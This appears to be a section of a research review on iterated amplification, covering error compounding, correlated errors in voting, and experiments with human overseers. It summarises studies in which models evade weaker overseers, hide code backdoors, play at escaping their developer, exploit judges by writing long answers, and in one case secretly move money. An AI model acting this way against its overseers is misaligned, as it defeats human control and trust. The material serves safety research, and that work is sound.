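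### Depth and length in experiments without people

Several experiments with machines alone show how accuracy changes as trees get deeper or chains get longer. (Errors also built up in OpenAI's book summaries, where people were involved.)

In the 2018 permutation task, accuracy falls only slightly from level to level, less than expected. The amplified system calls X twice, so the failure rate should roughly double with each level and grow sixteenfold over the task's four steps.

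Two features of the experiment probably helped. The lookups at the bottom of the tree were always correct, so no errors entered there. All levels also trained at the same time, so as X improved on small powers, the system produced better training answers for large ones. A loop that froze the model after each round would lose this second advantage.

In one task, the overseer also had built-in error correction. To find the first step on a shortest path, H asks X for a candidate, then gets a second one either from X or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. H looks up whether each candidate is really next to the starting point, discards any that are not, and compares distances if both remain. This is like a small vote, but it relies on a reliable fact instead of agreement between copies. The planner has few such facts. The planner can check a copy's claim about what a similar line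 cost to build against the records, but has no such check for its view of what riders value.

An early test on a language model went much worse. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave nested sums to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Working step by step, it got 66 per cent right with one level of nesting, 39 per cent with two and 17 per cent with three. If each level had repeated the first level's 66 per cent chance of success, three levels would have given 29 per cent, so the steps got harder as the expressions grew. In a second task, each function called several copies of a simpler one, so the work branched like an amplification tree. Accuracy there fell from 22 per cent to 5.7 and then 0.9 per cent. Splitting the work still beat answering directly at every depth, which is all that amplification needs to produce a training signal, but at the third level that signal was almost entirely noise.

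A more recent experiment, with a newer model than GPT-3, shows how far error correction can go. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system completed every move without an error.

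For each move, the system drew answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If one call is right with probability p, the required lead is k, and the task has N steps, the chance of getting through without any error is at least

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ᴺ

when the calls fail independently and p is above one half. With p at 99 per cent and no voting, a million-step task is hopeless. A lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of success, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of N, so reliability becomes cheap once the individual steps are good enough. This fits the favourable columns of the table above.

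The experiment supports a part of Christiano's hope that many people doubted, namely that a great many small calls can complete a long task without errors accumulating. However, the conditions made this easier. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly, so the copies could agree without discussion. They also tried a version closer to amplification, in which the model splits problems recursively and votes on how to split them, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Neither version trained a new model on the answers, so neither tests whether errors build up over rounds.

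Even in this uniform task, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, apparently because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong when it produces one. Some moves still had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

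Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting can fail on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them along a row. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. Using one call per move and the same three-vote lead, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76 per cent of the puzzles with 11 pieces a side but only 16 per cent of those with 12. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical ones. More votes did not help on these moves, because the majority was wrong.

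Pushkin and Abbé overcame the obstacle by having calls cover more moves when the first votes on a move disagreed. The model then predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system combined these predictions. The success rate rose to 56 per cent with 12 pieces a side and reached 76 per cent with 13. A wrong move often leads to contradictions later, which a call limited to one move cannot detect. Christiano favoured low-bandwidth oversight as protection against hostile inputs, but the same narrow view may stop a copy from catching its own mistakes.

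### How often copies fail together

Voting can thus handle a million steps in one puzzle and fail within two hundred in another. The difference comes from how the errors are spread over the questions. *Odds Law* (2026) states this as a theorem. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters does nothing for those situations. The same work gives a rule of thumb for the value of n voters whose errors have correlation γ:

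effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and it predicted losses on questions not used in the fitting. Shared errors again left a minimum loss that larger committees could not reduce.

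Several studies from 2026 measured how much copies of one model share their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflate such correlations somewhat, but the difference between the two still matters for amplification, because all its copies come from one model. Averaging the answers of all 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent.

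Voting among repeated calls also does little to improve accuracy on legal documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a majority vote over three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models. The test had only 30 questions, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, since a majority vote corrects a lone wrong answer but also overrules a lone correct one.

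*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a harder case, 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. It averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a best of 42. Yet with 20 attempts, the same model found the right answer at least once on about 45.5 problems. On several problems, the model could find the right answer, but a more common wrong answer outvoted it. To make the errors less alike, Nitarach gave the attempts different instructions, such as to work backwards or to start with small cases. This did not reliably improve the score, and the most even mix of instructions did slightly worse. Nitarach suggests choosing answers by checking them against the problem instead of counting votes, but did not test this.

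Using different models may make errors more independent on some tasks, but on others the models share their mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

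These correlations cannot be used directly in the formula with s and ε, because they don't measure the share of questions on which every copy fails. Still, a shared failure rate of 0.08 per cent was enough to cancel the benefit of voting in the ten-question example, and copies of a current model probably share at least that many failures on hard questions. Voting can work better where every step is as simple as moving a disk, or where H can check a subanswer against a known fact.

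The studies also measure mistakes rather than misaligned answers, which copies of a model may be more likely to share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers handing alignment research to AI agents, lists shared weights, training processes and data among the reasons to expect agents' work to be more correlated than human researchers' work. It also warns that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers would find hard to spot. Neither a vote among copies nor the planner's common sense gives much protection against such errors. A search found no study of whether copies of one model mislead an overseer on the same questions, which one would need to know to apply the arithmetic to alignment.

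### Chains of overseers

The rounds of iterated amplification also form a chain in which each model helps to produce, and perhaps to check, a stronger successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable such a chain would be. It treats each link as a game between a Guard, a weaker model that oversees, and a Houdini, a stronger model that tries to evade oversight. If the Guard wins, it has kept control of the stronger model, which then becomes the Guard in the next link. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each link.

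Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A long chain has smaller gaps between neighbours but more chances to fail. In the simplest case, where skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, let G be the total gap, n the number of links, and D the advantage that a Guard has over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

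[1 + 10^((G/n − D)/400)]⁻ⁿ

With a gap of 400 points and an overseer advantage of 400, one link succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two links 58 per cent and three links 56 per cent. Without the advantage, one link succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two links 6 per cent. More links therefore help only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

To find out whether it is, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, a group of villagers has to work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which the Houdini may have hidden a flaw, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping from the company that built it. From the results, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate of the best possible chain when the final Houdini is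 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, which makes the Debate figure less encouraging. The rates fall further as the gap widens. In three of the games, models' skill as Guards rose faster with general capability than their skill as Houdinis, so longer chains of oversight become worthwhile at larger gaps. In Backdoor Code, skill as Houdinis rose faster, and beyond a certain gap a single step of oversight was best.

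These are estimates, because the experiments simulated only single links. Engels and colleagues point out that real links may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or fade. For example, errors could compound if a Guard is fooled once, because the model it wrongly trusts then oversees the next one. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that acquired a bad goal in training might be better or worse at hiding it.

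The Guard in this chain works alone and is weaker than the model it oversees, whereas iterated amplification relies on a teacher stronger than its student. The low success rates are therefore less relevant to ordinary distillation than to Hubinger's proposal, in which overseers inspect a model for signs of deception. Engels and colleagues did not test how much amplification would improve the Guard's success rate by letting it consult copies of itself.

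## What happens when the overseers are real people

The Guards in those simulated chains were language models, and the overseer in the 2018 experiments was a short program. But the safety argument assumes a human overseer, and whatever people do badly when they split questions, weigh subanswers and write conclusions goes into the training data.

Unlike a program, the city planner may not treat the same question the same way every time. After two hundred cost questions in a day, the planner will probably start accepting subanswers without much thought. Two planners given the same subanswers may also recommend different designs because they disagree about how much an unreliable bus matters to the people who depend on it.

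People's mistakes should do little harm if they are scattered, because training can average them out, as it can with mistakes by X. But if most planners share a habit, such as trusting fluent answers, H′ will learn it as if it were part of good judgement. Disagreement about what counts as a good answer is harder to deal with, since H′ may learn the most common view or a blend that no planner holds.

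### Problems solved in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the earliest experiments with people in H's position. It was studying "factored cognition", the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member works on a small piece and knows little about the rest. The experiments involved only people, with no machine learning. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two web applications for this work. Mosaic arranges a task as a tree of questions. Relay imposes no tree, so that the researchers could see how people split up problems on their own.

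From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers used Relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a short program to solve. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes to the next player, who had not seen the earlier work. Ought expected a problem to take one person 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours on the 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, but players were spread unevenly and only 25 problems had more than five players.

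The longest chain had 41 players, and it failed at least partly because no one fixed one wrong line of code. Players could not find the mistake in a program of that size in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

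Ought drew only weak conclusions, because the players were inexperienced and it made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Relay also differs from amplification, since its players worked in sequence and inherited all the earlier work, while a copy in a tree sees only its own subquestion. Still, the 41-player chain shows how short turns can preserve an error, because every player was allowed to fix the faulty line but none had time to find it.

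### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), was closer to a tree. It tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones if each person saw only one step of the supporting argument.

Each trial used a film review by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The employee then built a tree of support, with subclaims beneath the claim and short quotations from the review beneath each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the material beneath it. At least four people judged every step, and Ought accepted the main claim only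 if every step passed.

Of the 51 trees, 49 had enough judgments at every step, and those 49 received 2,722 judgments in total. Ought compared three depths. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 there were subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

| Depth | Accuracy | Claims accepted | False claims among those accepted | True claims rejected |
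|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 11 | 1 | 14 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees.)

These figures make the method look better than it is. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. With other rules, accuracy at depth 2 dropped to 0.59 or 0.55. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, since 25 of the 49 were false. Depth 2 classified 34 trees correctly, only one more than depth 1, and Ought says that its results do not show whether the two depths differ.

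The judges disagreed widely about the same step, which is why the choice of rule mattered so much. They also tended to believe the claims, with an average estimate above 50 per cent for most steps, even where an expert had deliberately written a false claim. More judges would smooth out the disagreement but not remove this bias.

To study the mistakes, Ought used a rule that passed a step if roughly three quarters of the estimates were above 50 per cent. Nine false claims got through. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight (largely the same ones) a single step was too complicated. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's pleasure that it was spreading, but the reviewer was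 pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could use only quotations, which made it hard to show that evidence was missing.

Other false claims survived because the evidence against them was scattered across the review. Two quotations called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", so judges took them for high-school students. Details elsewhere in the review made clear that they were adults, but Ought could not fit those details into a 200-character quotation. Dai had predicted this sort of failure, arguing that overseers with a narrow view would read too literally and miss ambiguities without knowing it.

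The experiment bears on safety because the expert behind each false claim was trying to make it look well supported. The judges were in the position H is in when a copy returns a misleading subanswer. They accepted nine of 25 false claims, or 36 per cent. In the earlier calculation about hostile inputs, deeper trees are safer only if a planner who asks three questions at each level lets through fewer than a third of the corrupted answers. The comparison is loose, since Ought counted whole trees and had several judges for each step, but it suggests that people would not easily stay below that limit. The strictest rule let through only one false claim in 25 but rejected 14 of 24 true ones, so a loop trained only on what such judges accepted would throw away most of its good answers.

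Ought listed several flaws in its experimental design. The same employee wrote each claim and the argument for it, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment, and some people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought hoped to go on to trees of depth 5 and to whole collections of books, but later turned to other work.

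### Summaries of books the overseers had not read

OpenAI followed up its plan to bring in real people with a much larger project, and Christiano was one of the researchers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A labeller (a person paid to write or rate summaries) needed more than 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks that Wu and colleagues divided the work into.

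A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They also chose the better of two of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues used these choices to train it by reinforcement learning. So a program split the task, the model supplied the subanswers, and people judged how well the model combined them.

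At the higher levels, labellers judged a summary only against the shorter summaries beneath it, without going back to the book. A summary that faithfully repeated an error from a lower one therefore deserved a good mark. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand in a dance. The model was given only the local passage and summarised this as a marriage proposal, which a labeller one level up would have had no reason to doubt.

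For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model earned a 6 for more than 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 per cent, but on average its summaries were much worse than those people wrote. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues explain that errors from every level end up in the final summary, while the rating of a step doesn't count errors in its input. So people can approve each step of a tree and still dislike the result. The same problem would apply to honesty. If a copy of the model left out an awkward fact near the bottom of the tree, a labeller higher up would be rating a faithful summary of an incomplete text.

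A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joined them, did about as well as one trained on every level of the tree. The last full-tree model, which had the most training, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug or bad luck.

They suggest that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they were reading were less coherent. If so, the overseers' reliability depended on the model they were overseeing, whereas the error arithmetic above gives H a fixed chance of going wrong. In amplification, a weak X would make H's judgements noisier, and the next X would learn from those judgements.

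Each newly trained model also writes somewhat different summaries from its predecessor, so above the lowest level, the model always works on text unlike the text it trained on. Wu and colleagues write that they did not systematically measure how serious this was, but they noticed that further training on the lowest level generally improved ratings one level up. That is reassuring about quality, but it is an informal impression and does not show whether anything besides quality changed.

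They briefly mention a smaller case of drift. When they continued reinforcement learning from the previous reinforcement-learned model, the summaries became less varied, and at one point the model strongly favoured openings in which somebody "reflects". They therefore restarted each time from the latest model trained on human examples. Roe and colleagues later reached similar advice by experiment, finding that the traits they studied grew most reliably when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights.

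The project had people, a tree and repeated training, but it never distilled the whole task into one call. Wu and colleagues trained a single model that could summarise a passage or a group of summaries, but producing a book summary still meant running the entire tree. They explain that a model mapping a book straight to a summary would need to take in the whole book at once, and theirs could read only 2,048 tokens, far less than a 100,000-word novel. They add that such a model would not have saved much computation, because most of the computation went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree. Both reasons are sensible for a project about summaries, but the first no longer applies, since many current models can read a whole novel at once.

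Wu and colleagues left out distillation, the step where the third premise could fail. Because the tree runs every time, a reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back to a passage, and Wu and colleagues count this among the method's advantages. A reader could not do this with a distilled model.

### People checking a confident model

The labellers in the book project chose between two summaries from the same model. The planner has a harder job, because copies of X return answers to questions the planner could not easily answer alone. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 study how well people in that position judge a model.

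In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

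Participants who had the list got 73 per cent right, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so people who believed it every time would have done at least as well as those who spent 20 minutes on each answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research gave them some information about whether to believe it.

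Their explanations make the mechanism fairly clear. Many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Experts reviewed the suggested research questions for the items GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment with 192 participants gave a similar result for a second simple protocol. People who could chat freely with a weaker model scored 69 per cent, while the model alone scored 75. Those who also read a one-turn argument for each side scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

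Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people talking with a model had beaten both the model and unaided people. On general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and each further exchange was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. Questions about long stories showed no such pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That policy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it provides no oversight on questions where the model knows more, which are the ones iterated amplification is meant to handle.

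Their null result comes from testing two simple forms of help with non-expert judges on two-choice questions, and they warn against generalizing it to all oversight. Overseers in amplification also choose the subquestions, which participants in the main experiment did not do.

The form of a model's help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini models. They tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the 280 sentences about which the AI checker was least confident. People who saw the checker's verdict, evidence and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 73.3 per cent, against 69.3 per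 cent for unaided people. They did better than unaided people when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Subanswers in amplification are normally just conclusions. For example, when the planner asks which design costs less, it gets back the name of a design. Jain and colleagues' result is a reason to have the copies return the evidence instead, though this gives the planner more to read and combine.

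The advantage did not last. In a later wave, unaided accuracy among raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all the sentences. Evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate than unaided raters. A test of how well H uses subanswers in the first round may therefore be a poor guide to the fifth, when both H and X have changed.

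People did benefit from a longer exchange in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, which recruited 507 people, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each to argue for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, from 51 to 49 per cent, when participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time.

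The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent on a two-choice question is still a weak training signal. Combining people's votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help, with accuracy going from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. This is a little discouraging for reliability amplification, in which copies negotiate a common answer. Plain voting looks a little more promising, at least among people, whose mistakes vary more than those of one model's copies.

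The same debates helped language models much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, possibly by chance. No method of pooling several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved accuracy significantly. Evidence that people can judge an argument is therefore not enough to show that H′, a model trained to imitate them, can do so too.

A strong arguer could also exploit people's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies how rhetorical techniques aimed at known biases sway people who judge AI debates. It notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (leaning on the first figure they hear) and to hindsight bias. In a tree, the first subanswer about cost could anchor how the planner reads the others.

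### When splitting hides the question

In all of these experiments, people judged whether an answer was right. Some tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) involved judging whether an AI assistant had behaved badly, which is much closer to alignment. There, a model split each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and passed others to crowd workers.

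In one task, an assistant tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split its review of the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them itself with high confidence, and sent none to a person. Neither set of subtasks included checking whether the assistant or agent was acting suspiciously.

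Splitting a task helped when its parts were independent and hurt when somebody had to see the whole or needed expertise the crowd workers lacked. One suggested remedy is to allow only five or six subtasks and require that one of them be the step that decides the answer.

A defender of amplification could fairly object that a person should have done the splitting, since a planner who wants to know whether a contractor's assistant can be trusted would presumably ask outright. But H′ would do most of the splitting, and if it splits questions as this model did, the humans at the leaves may answer every question carefully without ever being asked the one that matters.

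### People, rounds and distillation together

| Study | What people did | Who split the task | Did a model train on the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, relay | Wrote code and notes in short turns | The players | No |
| Ought, claim trees | Judged single steps | The expert who wrote the claim | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrote and compared summaries | A fixed algorithm | Yes, repeatedly, but only on single steps |
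| Recchia and colleagues | Checked a model's answers | No splitting | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Checked facts with AI help | The AI checker, into separate claims | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Judged debates | No splitting | No |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Answered some of the subtasks | A model | None found |

A search found no published study that put people in H's place, distilled the whole task into a model, and then repeated the process with that model as their assistant. The self-training studies in the section on distillation repeated the training but had no human overseer. This gap matters because X may get a great deal of practice at persuading its overseers over several rounds in which human approval decides what enters the training set. The model in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had no practice at persuading the participants.

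*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect, though it used a weaker language model as the judge. In preliminary runs, the model playing the critic soon began to win by writing very long answers, which the judge favoured. Word limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that, without such restrictions, this kind of training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They caution that their weak judge is an imperfect stand-in for people overseeing a superhuman system. People might not favour long answers, but they would probably have other weaknesses that a model could exploit, and a single round would be too short to reveal them.

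*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of a person who checks a model's claims and sometimes carries out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs it incorrectly, and whoever applies the method has to supply both rates. Ought's nine false claims out of 25 are a crude estimate of something like the first rate, from people who saw single steps of arguments about film reviews they had not read. Neither rate has a published estimate for people working with copies of a model that has already learned from their earlier judgements.

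## Experiments that could test the claims

Researchers could use current models to estimate both of those rates and most of the other quantities the safety argument depends on. Some of the people who developed iterated amplification proposed experiments early on. None would have measured alignment over several rounds, but an experiment that did could borrow from them.

### Early proposals

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) outlined three projects to extend the 2018 work. The first would train a model to solve school mathematics problems by splitting them into smaller ones. To find the derivative of a complicated function at x = 1, for example, the model would simplify the function, differentiate it and then substitute the number. They hoped this would help most with larger quantities than the model had met in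 training, where the best ordinary model of the time got only 50 per cent right. The second would train a model on the internal steps of ordinary computer programs and compress those steps into a single call. The third would have a model choose between a quick answer and a slower one that used splitting, depending on how confident it was.

All three projects measure accuracy or efficiency. Evans and colleagues also ask how robust the amplified system is to noise in its training data, and whether some ways of splitting problems tolerate errors better than others. The mathematics project could therefore have tested whether errors compound. The project on quick and slow answers might also have been useful for safety, because a person can read the steps of a slow answer. But a model that is good at estimating whether its quick answer is right may be bad at noticing when that answer is misleading.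 As of June 2019, Evans and colleagues were not working on the projects themselves and were looking for collaborators.

Christiano suggested two tests involving hostile inputs. Both concern meta-execution, the scheme in which no copy sees the whole input, and he pointed out that they don't require an AI because people can play the copies. In the first, people evaluate arguments abstractly, through messages and pointers, to check whether they judge at least as well as when they read the arguments directly. In the second, people try to reach decisions without any of them ever encountering a chosen simple idea, even when the inputs are adversarial. If the idea were bankruptcy, one group would judge contractors' bids in small pieces while an opposing group wrote bids designed to make someone think of it.

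Christiano spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it. A search found no published results from either test. Both would need fairly few resources, but neither involves training, so they could show whether one tree contains an attack but not what the next model learns from it.

### What to measure

A team could start with an open language model, X₀, that is good enough to split questions into subquestions. Before any training, the team would measure X₀'s accuracy, honesty, refusals of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction. In each round, it would take the same measurements of the amplified system, Amplify^H(Xₙ), and then of the distilled model, Xₙ₊₁. Comparing Xₙ with Amplify^H(Xₙ) would test the second premise of the induction, and comparing Amplify^H(Xₙ) with Xₙ₊₁ would test the third.

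Some of the measurement tools for these experiments already exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator, and 30 more about whether it passes up resources that its task does not need. Conditional acceptance counts as not aligned. These questions measure something close to part of what Christiano means by corrigibility, but they ask what the model would do and don't test what it does in a real situation.

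Honesty is harder to measure because the team has to distinguish failing to find a fact from withholding it. Suppose the records show that the bridge in design B will need replacing in fifteen years. The team first asks a neutral question about the bridge. If the model reports the problem, the team asks again in a conversation where the planner has said they favour design B. If the model then omits the problem, that counts as a failure of honesty, because it has already shown that it can find the fact. If the model misses the problem both times, that counts against its accuracy.

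The team should keep the results for each kind of behaviour separate, since an average can hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them clearly did. The team should also test models with their step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

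The task has to be deep enough for ten rounds. If H splits every question in two, each round doubles the material that one call has to cover, and a question ten levels up depends on 1,024 leaves. These could be maintenance records, rider complaints and invoices from two bus lines. Evans and colleagues warn that a single call cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree, so accuracy may stop rising before the tenth round. Any rounds after accuracy stops rising would be weak evidence, because the claim is that alignment survives while capability grows.

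### Five arms

The team runs five versions of the training, called arms, on the same questions and for the same number of steps:

- The full loop, in which H′ imitates the overseer and each new model assists in the next round.
- Distillation without amplification, in which each model trains on the previous model's direct answers, with no splitting and no overseer.
- A frozen teacher, in which the first amplified system, Amplify^H(X₀), writes the training answers for all ten rounds.
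- Training on true answers, which the team can look up because it built the questions from known records.
- A seeded fault, in which the full loop starts from a model that the team has deliberately made worse in a known way.

Training on true answers shows how much damage fine-tuning itself does, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If refusals fell by five points after this training and by six after the full loop, the loop would account for only about one point of the drop.

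Distillation without amplification resembles the recursive self-distillation that eroded refusals in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If the full loop loses as much honesty as this arm does, splitting questions and having an overseer did not protect it. If the full loop stays honest while this arm becomes less so, that would be the first direct evidence that amplification preserves honesty as its defenders expect.

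The arm with a frozen teacher tests whether drift comes from models teaching their own successors. If only the arms with changing teachers drift, developers could try to replace teachers less often or restart each round from the same base model. A frozen teacher stays at the level of the first round and cannot answer the largest questions well, so the team should compare alignment in this arm only on questions that both systems can handle.

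The seeded fault shows whether the measurements can detect a fault of known size, which Kaplan compares to checking a scale with a standard weight. If the team makes X₀ favour one contractor in 5 per cent of comparisons and the honesty score does not change, a steady honesty score elsewhere means little. The seeded fault also tests Christiano's "broad basin of attraction". If he is right, the fault should shrink over the rounds. The team could seed one fault that shows in the subanswers and another that shows only in the original documents, which H doesn't read, because an overseer has a chance to correct only the first.

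### Planting a bad leaf

To test whether a tree keeps a corrupted answer from affecting its final answer, the team replaces one leaf's answer with a false one and checks whether the answer at the root changes. The team should pick leaves where an overseer who believed the false answer would reach a different conclusion. Otherwise a tree could seem robust only because the false answer was irrelevant.

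Model answers vary from run to run, so the root answer will sometimes change by chance. The team can estimate how often this happens by running each tree twice without a bad leaf, then subtract that rate from the rate of change with a bad leaf. Kaplan calls this kind of comparison, between two samples of the same system, a null test.

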